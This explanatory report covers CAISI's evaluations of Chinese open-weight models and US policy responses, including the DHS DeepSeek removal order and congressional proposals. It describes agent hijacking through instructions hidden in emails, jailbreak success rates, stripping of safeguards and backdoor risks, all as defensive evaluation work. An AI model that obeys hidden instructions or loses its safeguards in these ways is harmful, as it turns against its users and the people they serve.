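The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tests AI models and publishes the results. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that NIST has renamed the centre because a White House order told agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six assessments of Chinese open-weight models.

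| Model | Published | What CAISI tested |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, misuse, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Capability, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Capability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, misuse |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK) | 23 July 2026 | Hacking ability, and whether safeguards limited it |
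| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | Hacking ability |

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model's lead was widest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

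DeepSeek's models did much worse on security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

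NIST's announcement gives a ratio of 12 but omits the actual rates, which could be 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%. An insurer deciding whether to let a model read claimants' letters needs those rates.

In December CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Censorship was much heavier in Chinese than in English. The model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and about 7% in English, so a company with Chinese-speaking customers would learn little from testing in English alone. CAISI published no results on hijacking or misuse for this model.

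### How CAISI measured an eight-month lag

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It used a statistical method from school examinations that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The difference between the two determines the model's chance of completing the task, and every extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten. The last column of this table applies that formula to CAISI's scores.

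| Model | Ability score | Chance on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 43% |

An average across five fields may not show how well a model does the work a particular adopter needs. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, which tests rewriting a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A company that wants answers to science questions might reasonably ignore the eight-month gap.

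CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private so that developers can't train their models on it. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 had performed as well as American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and on those V4 performed as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Adopters rarely get such an independent check on a developer's claims, and it is probably the most useful part of these assessments.

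CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. It calculated these costs from DeepSeek's prices for its online service, so they are less useful to a company that runs the weights on its own machines, where costs differ.

### GLM-5.2 and resistance to hijacking

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of that year's assessments. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The main comparison models were Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview.

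GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The weakness to hijacking reported in the 2025 assessment therefore does not extend to all Chinese models.

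In the misuse tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models. With only 30 hacking requests, one answer changes the refusal rate by more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

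An adopter's priorities should depend on who uses the model. Resistance to misuse matters most for a public chatbot that anyone can question, while resistance to hijacking matters more for a model that sorts incoming mail for a few trusted employees.

### Hacking ability in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI carried out the Kimi K3 tests with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

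The agencies also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network with no active defenders. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but with so small a sample, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

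Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). In their own simulated tests, GLM-5.3's safeguards failed 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with CAISI's on GLM-5.2.

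These results should concern every company, including those that never run an open-weight model, because criminals can download GLM-5.3 too. The results are a reason to install security updates sooner, but they are much weaker evidence about whether GLM-5.3 would be a good or safe choice for handling insurance claims.

### Which files CAISI tested

CAISI usually runs the weights on machines it controls, as it did for the 2025 DeepSeek tests (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*) and for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. CAISI warns that tests of a developer's online service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A service can add filters or instructions that aren't in the weights. The results are therefore a better guide for a company that runs GLM-5.2 itself than for one that buys access from Z.ai.

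The agencies published their assessment of Kimi K3, however, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, when adopters didn't yet have a file to compare with the one tested. The way the model was hosted also limited which tests the agencies could run. Someone would have to repeat a few of the tests on the published weights to confirm that the results apply to them.

Even the detailed GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't fully identify what CAISI tested.

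| Detail | What CAISI published for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Source of the weights | Hugging Face |
| Version | GLM-5.2, stored at 8-bit precision |
| Hash or exact version identifier | None |
| Chips | NVIDIA H200, B200 and B300 |
| Software that served the model | None named |
| Settings | Those the developer recommends |
| Scores | Given for each capability test, with margins of error |

Z.ai could replace the files on Hugging Face without changing the model's name, so anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 today can't be certain of getting the files CAISI tested.

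The missing software and settings matter too. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Without that prompt, scores were 5% to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 also has two official scores on ExploitBench, 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one. The difference might be due to chance or to a change in the setup, and neither publication mentions it.

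### Results for altered copies

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision, rather than the 16 bits of the unquantized version, because Z.ai seemed to serve it to customers at 8 bits. To check that the lower precision hadn't made the model noticeably worse, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test.

This was a sensible check of capability, but it doesn't show whether quantization changed how often the model refuses requests or obeys hidden instructions. It could also miss a small loss of capability, because the GPQA-Diamond score has a two-point margin of error. A hobbyist's 4-bit copy would need its own tests.

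Further training can change a model much more. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description on Hugging Face, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from later training. Yet it scores more than twice as high on tests of building software attacks. An insurer that fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on customer letters won't change its hacking ability nearly as much, but another publisher might, and CAISI's July scores would then badly understate the derivative's abilities.

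Safeguards are less likely than capabilities to carry over from one copy of a model to another. CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, and it didn't test any copies with the safeguards removed. The refusal rates CAISI measured therefore apply only to copies that still have their safeguards.

CAISI could use the kind of signed statement described earlier to tie each result to a file. The statement should also give the test's version and settings, because both can affect a score. For the toy model whose hash begins 4e074085, it might record that hidden instructions hijacked the model in 2 of 100 trials.

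A company with the rounded copy, whose hash begins d4735e3a, would need a new test. If hidden instructions hijacked that copy in 6 of 100 trials, the difference from a 2% rate could still be random. Testers would need about 375 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the two rates.

Not every change calls for a full set of new tests. CAISI could publish a rule like this one with each result.

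| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| None, and every hash matches | Nothing, if the settings are also the same |
| Another file format, with identical weights | A short comparison of answers, to catch faults in the conversion |
| New conversation template or standing instructions | Hijacking, refusals and censorship |
| Quantization to 8 bits | A sample of capability tests, plus hijacking and refusals |
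| Quantization to 4 bits or fewer | Everything that matters for the intended use |
| Fine-tuning or merging | Everything that matters for the intended use, including abilities the base model lacked |

### The comparison models

An adopter who has decided to run an open-weight model wants to know how Kimi compares with gpt-oss. CAISI's summary concentrates on the gap between Kimi and the leading American models, but the 2025 scores also include gpt-oss. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of eight tests, including 56% to 43% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests a model on fixing real software faults. GPT-5 beat Kimi on seven of the eight.

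The capability tables for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 don't include any American open-weight model. One of the models they do include, Mythos Preview, was available only to selected users. The strongest models are the right comparison for measuring competition between countries, which is part of CAISI's job, but they are often not the right comparison for a buyer.

The security tests have a similar problem. CAISI ran the closed models with the filters their developers normally provide and the open-weight models without any added filters, reasoning that customers would use them this way. That is fair, but a company can add its own filter to an open-weight model, and the results don't show how much this would help.

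### The focus on China

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models, so the choice of country was a political decision. When the first results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. MeriTalk pointed out that the report was more cautious than Lutnick. CAISI called its results preliminary and said that including a model didn't imply an endorsement.

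One reply is that Chinese models need outside testing more. Just Security's August 2026 article *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that American developers publish extensive tests of their own models and Chinese developers don't. GLM-5.2 partly fits this description, since Z.ai hadn't published results for hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and DeepSeek V4's low cost, so it doesn't seem to report only bad news. But American developers are still reporting on their own models, and companies that run gpt-oss would also benefit from an independent test.

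CAISI's results don't support another claim that Just Security attributes to CAISI, that alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is deepening with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Chinese. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as the older R1-0528 and relatively uncensored in English, and the assessments of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no censorship scores.

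NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre should look for backdoors in adversaries' models, but the same three assessments don't test for them either. A good score on hijacking is not evidence that a model has no backdoors.

### Speed and business use

The article's author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". The author recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the Commerce Department then held back the results for months.

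CAISI has since become faster. It published its results on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release and on Kimi K3 after 7 days. Its results on GLM-5.3 came 34 days after release, or about 20 days after the weights came out. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the public probably waited at least a month for it. A company will usually have to decide without CAISI's results if it wants a model in its first week, but may have them if it can wait six weeks.

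Few of the tests resemble office work. CAISI's hijacking test, which uses simulated emails, a simulated calendar and simulated documents, comes closest. The others mostly involve hacking, programming, science and competition mathematics, and none involves summarising a contract or deciding an insurance claim. CAISI can't be expected to test every industry's work, but an insurer can use CAISI's results to choose two or three models and then test them on 500 old claims.

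Companies can't assume that their cloud provider has tested the models it offers for safety. Just Security found that Microsoft's documentation describes the models the company doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, as not "evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves safety testing to the customer.

### Britain, Japan and Estonia

The UK AI Security Institute has probably published more about AI models than any other government body, but until 2026 its published tests covered only American systems, according to Just Security. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own British assessment.

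In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI also published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, depending on the kind of task, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6. CAISI also found that the two models matched, which makes both results more credible. But a trend measured in months is more useful to a government planning its defences than to a company choosing a model.

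Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. American testers might not have thought to check for that, so small countries have good reason to run some tests of their own.

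The US, the UK and eight other governments already share testing methods through an international network. If they also published the hashes of the files they tested, an adopter could combine a British result on hacking with an American one on hijacking and know that both tests used the same model. When two agencies' scores differed, researchers could also rule out different files as the cause.

### Tests that adopters can run themselves

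CAISI will never test the insurer's own fine-tuned model, but it could help by releasing part of its private hijacking test as a kit for companies to run on their own copies. Several of its other tests, including the mathematics sets, are already public. CAISI should keep the rest of the hijacking test secret for its own assessments and replace the released questions regularly.

CAISI could also consider adopters when it chooses which models to test next. Testing a popular 4-bit copy of a model it has already evaluated would take little extra work, because the test questions and the original's scores already exist. If CAISI ran the hijacking test on both versions, with a few hundred trials each, adopters would have a public measurement of how much security a model loses in quantization, which they now lack.

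According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, evaluate AI at the purchasing stage. The two agencies could require each supplier to give the hashes of the model it delivers, run the kit on that exact version and repeat the relevant tests whenever a hash changes.

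## The November 2026 congressional report and the policies open to a government

On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It recommends better records and more testing. It also recommends banning Chinese models from federal contract work and from the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The report comes from the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan.

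### What the chairmen examined

The inquiry began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The chairmen added the delivery company DoorDash in July. They looked at where the models came from, how their makers trained them and how companies acquire them, according to their press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). All three companies handed over documents and briefed the committees' staff. The House Homeland Security Committee also lists classified briefings, closed roundtables and consultations with leading AI developers. Many of these developers sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones, so they had a stake in the outcome.

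The public already knew that all three companies used Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive had praised Qwen in October 2025, and a developer had revealed Cursor's base model. The letter to DoorDash cited a post by the company's co-founder, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026). The inquiry therefore provides much detail about how these companies use the models but little evidence of how many others do. The chairmen call the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive".

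Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb replied that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report.

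DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately.

### Why the use is hard to track

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. This largely explains the chairmen's first finding, that Chinese models are widely used but hard to trace. DoorDash's 25 families might have cost as little as $125,000 to run, too little to stand out in the accounts of a company with billions in revenue. Because the models run in the United States, there is also no traffic to China to detect. The committees accept that running them there greatly reduces the risk of user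 data reaching the developer.

The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models are probably harder to find than the comparison suggests, because an inspector can see a radio on a tower, but a model may be inside another company's product under another name.

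The comparison with network equipment is weaker on dependence, because the equipment needs parts and updates from its maker, while a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears. The chairmen reply that newer licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Those changes would mostly affect later versions, so a company could keep the version it has, although that version would gradually fall behind.

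Some of the report's evidence concerns dangers other than tampering. A Chinese military tender in July required bidders to integrate DeepSeek, which suggests that the army finds the model useful, but not that anyone altered the published weights. The chairmen also cite a finding that about $4,400 of work to strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. They also describe an attacker who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The last two examples are good reasons to worry about criminals, but restricting which models companies such as Airbnb may use wouldn't stop criminals from downloading them.

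### The recommendations

The 12 recommendations fall into five groups: building an American alternative, knowing what is running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, punishing illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, an American open-weight initiative, and the two bans. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the ban for federal systems and contract work would allow narrow waivers.

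A ban depends on good records, because an agency can't exclude Chinese models until it knows which products contain them. But a ban also makes those records harder to get, since a vendor that would lose a federal contract by naming Qwen has a strong reason to write "unknown" in its AIBOM. Cursor left its base model out of its launch announcement even though naming it would not have triggered a federal ban.

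### The order to remove DeepSeek

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already have. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It exempts national security systems. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

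Most of the risks DHS lists concern DeepSeek's own app and online service. The company's servers are in China, where the government has broad powers to access private companies' systems, and users' prompts may contain sensitive information. These risks don't apply to an agency that runs the weights on its own machines. DHS's only warning about the weights is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is possible with any developer's models.

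In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) calls third-party products a major tracking challenge. How an agency should search depends on where the model is running.

| Where the model is | What the agency can do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or website | Block the service and log network traffic | Use on employees' personal devices |
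| Agency machines, as an exact copy | Compare file hashes with DeepSeek's releases | Every quantized or fine-tuned copy |
| Agency machines, as an altered copy | Run a lineage test on the weights | Heavily altered copies, and models trained only on DeepSeek's answers |
| A vendor's servers | Search AIBOMs, question the vendor, compare answers | Vendors that don't know the base model or conceal it |

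Suppose an agency uses 200 AI products and ten of them contain a renamed DeepSeek derivative. The agency holds the weights for 60 products, including three of the ten. A lineage test as good as Cisco's would probably catch all three. If the agency compares the other 57 models with five DeepSeek base models, and the test wrongly matches 1.8% of unrelated pairs, it will also get about five false matches. Engineers can investigate eight matches individually. The seven derivatives on vendors' servers are a much bigger problem, because the agency depends mainly on what the vendors know and are willing to disclose about them.

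During the search, DHS encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic. Monitoring would reveal an employee using DeepSeek's website, but not a DeepSeek derivative running on a server in Virginia.

The agency also has to decide what counts as a "DeepSeek implementation". In 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions that are censored in China. The order seems to cover products built on it. DeepSeek has also published a version of Meta's Llama that it trained on R1's answers. A comparison of weights would identify this model as a Llama derivative, but the order covers it because it is DeepSeek's product. If an American university trained Llama on R1's answers, it would be much less clear whether the order applied. A search of configuration files might also wrongly flag Moonshot's Kimi K2, because its design is close to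 that of DeepSeek-V3, even though Moonshot trained its own weights.

### What contractors have to look for

DHS issued the order under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Orders under this law bind contractors through a standard contract clause, which Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) explains in connection with an earlier order against the software company Acronis. Contractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months, and make a "reasonable inquiry" if an order could affect their supply chain. Under the Acronis order, a contractor that found a banned product had to report it within three business days and send a second report ten days later, according to the National Law Review.

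As first written, the clause defined a reasonable inquiry as a search of information the contractor already has, and required no audit. A vendor whose supplier never mentioned DeepSeek could search its files, find nothing and comply while selling the government a DeepSeek derivative. For AI models, the clause would work better if it required contractors to run a lineage test on any weights they hold and to ask their suppliers exactly which base model the product is built on.

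The deadline for exceptions also suits equipment better than models. Agencies have 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. The signed order is dated 24 July, but DHS published it on 20 October, and the notice doesn't specify which date counts. The deadline is therefore either 22 September or 19 December. An agency that discovers a derivative next spring will have missed both dates, so it would make more sense to start the 60 days when the agency finds the product.

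A Senate bill covers less and would be easier to enforce. Its definition, given in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, is limited to the DeepSeek application and successors from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from companies High Flyer owns. The bill would not cover a hobbyist's renamed copy, but it would cover the app and online service, which present the clearest of the risks that DHS describes.

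### How NIST guidance becomes binding

NIST's technical guidance doesn't bind private companies, but a government can make it binding by writing it into contracts. The best-known example is SP 800-171, which NIST first published in 2015. It explains how a company should protect sensitive but unclassified government information on its own systems. The version now in use for defence contracts has 110 requirements, such as limiting who can log in and keeping records of what users do.

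A Defense Department contract clause gave companies holding such information until the end of 2017 to meet the requirements. Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors who handle the information, so the NIST guideline now binds small machine shops that have never dealt with the institute.

The department at first relied on companies to assess themselves. A company starts with 110 points, loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, and can score as low as −203. The contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in 2021. In 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was −142. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had misled the government. Since November 2025 the department has been phasing in a certification scheme that will require many contractors to use an outside assessor.

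A standard for AI models could follow the same route. NIST would write a short list of requirements, for example that a supplier record each model's hash, name its exact base model and keep the evidence for both. Agencies would put the list into their contracts, and suppliers would pass it on to the companies that provide their models. A supplier that knowingly gave false answers could owe the government money, as MORSECORP did, which is a stronger incentive than a voluntary code provides.

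The history of SP 800-171 also suggests two changes. Outside certification came ten years after the first publication, and in that time self-assessment produced some badly wrong scores. An agency that buys AI models could spot-check suppliers from the first year, because hashing a file or testing a model's lineage is much cheaper than auditing a company's whole network. The agency should also keep its list of requirements short, because a small supplier that can't afford to meet 110 of them may stop selling to the government.

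Federal buyers are already writing their own AI contract terms. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes a General Services Administration clause that would give the government ownership of custom work on an AI system and forbid suppliers from training models on government data. The same clause could easily require suppliers to name the exact base model. DHS has gathered several supply-chain bans in one part of its purchasing rules, including the ban on TikTok and the requirement to follow orders like the one on DeepSeek.

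### Six instruments compared

A government can choose among advice, information, testing, contract terms, legal duties and bans. These differ in who pays for them and what they can detect.

| Instrument | Who bears the cost | What it would catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Adopters, mostly in staff time | Careless downloads and unsafe file formats | Companies that most need it ignore it |
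| Public register of hashes | Taxpayers, a small amount | Altered files and impostors' uploads | Honest derivatives don't match, and buyers may read a listing as approval |
| Public testing service | Taxpayers, a large amount | Weak safeguards, easy hijacking and exaggerated test scores | Results come late, rare triggers go unnoticed and altered copies need new tests |
| Procurement terms | Suppliers, who pass much of it on in their prices | Missing or false records in products the government buys | Small suppliers drop out, and other buyers get no direct protection |
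| Legal duties | Every company the law covers | Vendors that would not otherwise name their base model | Anonymous and foreign publishers are hard to reach |
| Ban | Users of the banned models and their customers | Open use of the named developers' models | Vendors rename models or don't know what they contain, and the substitutes may be no safer |

The register is probably the best value. An office of five people might cost $1 million a year, and it could cover the 200 models that account for about half of the downloads on Hugging Face. The register would not show adopters how a model behaves, but it would make the other policies work better, because test results, contracts and bans could all refer to an exact file by its publicly recorded hash.

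Testing costs far more. If a thorough test costs $300,000, testing those 200 models would cost $60 million. A House bill would give CAISI $300 million over three fiscal years, or an average of $100 million a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That would cover the tests, but CAISI also has to evaluate closed models and set standards, and the bill would give it a role in open-source security. It would therefore have to choose which models to test.

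Procurement terms reach fewer companies than a law but are easier to revise. They may also help private buyers, because a vendor that has prepared an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) for a federal agency can give the same document to an insurer at almost no extra cost.

### A duty to disclose Chinese models

The Trump administration has considered a measure short of a ban: legally requiring American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. According to AsiaOne, Treasury and White House officials have discussed the plan, partly because publicity might discourage companies from using the models and avoid the need for new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It isn't clear whether the plan has much support inside the administration. Moolenaar welcomed it as "an important step".

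Disclosure would help customers who care about a model's country of origin, but the label "Chinese AI" alone would be of little use for security. A customer who knows only that Airbnb uses a Chinese model can't tell whether a newly discovered flaw in one version of Qwen affects Airbnb. The customer would need to know the exact model and version, and that information would be just as useful for an American model.

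The plan would also need a definition of a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company, uses a version of Qwen that it describes as "substantially retrained". Cursor says its own training used three quarters of the computing power behind Composer 2. If the rule exempted models with enough retraining, vendors would have a reason to do just enough to qualify. It would be simpler to require every vendor to name the base model and let customers decide how much it matters.

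A website notice might face a challenge in court. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down the part of a rule that made companies say on their websites if their products had not been found free of minerals linked to war in the Congo. The court held that the government can't force companies to criticise their own products in this way. A statement such as "this service uses Qwen 3" is more plainly factual, so it would be easier to defend, especially if the same rule applied to gpt-oss and Llama.

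### The case for restrictions by country

The best argument for treating Chinese models differently is that tests can't rule out a backdoor, so it is reasonable to consider who made a model and who could put pressure on them. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a developer in a hostile country has planted a fixed-phrase backdoor, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a developer elsewhere has. A clean result from Microsoft's scanner would lower the first figure to about 1 in 780, which is still higher than the chance for an untested model from the other developer.

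However, nobody knows the true figures, and the argument doesn't apply equally to every use. A hostile government might well want a backdoor in software that controls a power station, but it would gain much less from one in a program that summarises complaints about holiday flats. The chairmen's proposed infrastructure ban reflects this difference by covering only high-risk functions. Their proposed federal ban is broader and would cover contract work in which a hidden fault could do little damage.

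Publishing the weights also makes some attacks harder. A developer that hosts a model can secretly give one customer a different version, but it can't change a file the customer has already downloaded and hashed. A backdoor triggered by particular names or topics could still target one agency, even though everyone has the same weights.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security for a lower initial cost, and that China uses state support to eliminate competition. His first point supports requiring tests at least as well as it supports a ban.

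### Standards for every model, and certificates

A government could apply standards to every model, whatever its origin, instead of banning Chinese models. A ban wouldn't cover poisoned training data at an American laboratory, a model uploaded by an impostor, or a faulty quantized copy of Llama. It would also exclude Chinese models that do well on particular tests, as GLM-5.2 did on hijacking.

Earlier federal advice was closer to this approach. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government collect evidence on powerful open-weight models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks became serious enough. It proposed looking at the gap between open and closed models and at signs of harm in practice. Thresholds let developers know what would lead to restrictions, but they work only if agencies publish them and test often enough to notice when a model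 crosses one.

Others would certify AI models the way laboratories certify electrical goods. Fedasiuk's proposed safety certificate for weights is one example. Buyers would look for a mark and wouldn't have to understand the tests. But electrical goods are finished when they leave the factory, while people alter a popular model thousands of times after its release, and most of those people couldn't pay for a new certificate.

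Under NIST's certification scheme for encryption software, laboratories check an exact version, and the process often takes more than a year. If the maker then fixes a security flaw, the repaired version may have no certificate until a laboratory checks the change. Some agencies have had to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. Models change faster than encryption software, so they would need certificates that expire within months and a quick check for small changes. It would be more realistic to have publishers sign a declaration for most derivatives, and to reserve outside certification for high-risk uses.

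### Objections to bans

Critics argue that bans protect established companies from competition. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, call the inquiry politically driven and expect restrictions to raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the chairmen also concede that American developers don't yet offer open-weight models with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility as Chinese ones. In the ranking they cite, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A company that lost access to Qwen might therefore turn to closed models from the American developers the committees consulted.

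The extra cost of switching models would vary a lot between companies. If each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries takes 2,000 tokens, and another model costs $2 more per million tokens, switching would cost Airbnb $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which it could easily afford. A start-up whose whole product is a fine-tuned Chinese model would have to repeat its training on another base and might lose customers in the meantime. The chairmen's plan for an American open-weight initiative would reduce these costs, and a ban would be fairer if good substitutes were available before it took effect.

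Free speech is a problem for only some bans. The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, and in 2018 a federal appeals court rejected the Russian company Kaspersky's challenge to a law that kept its software off federal systems. A law that stopped private citizens from publishing or downloading weights would be much harder to defend. American courts have treated source code as protected speech, although they haven't settled whether weights, which nobody can read, deserve the same protection.

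In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, mainly because of the data the app collected on its users. An American company that runs Qwen on its own machines sends no data to Alibaba, so the decision is of limited help to the government, which would have to rely on a different danger and show evidence of it.

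### Pending bills

Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would bar federal systems from using any model from a foreign adversary, including China. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) presents the bill as a way to build on the DeepSeek order. That order doesn't apply to Alibaba, and Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The bill has had support from both parties since its introduction in 2025, when the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi co-sponsored it.

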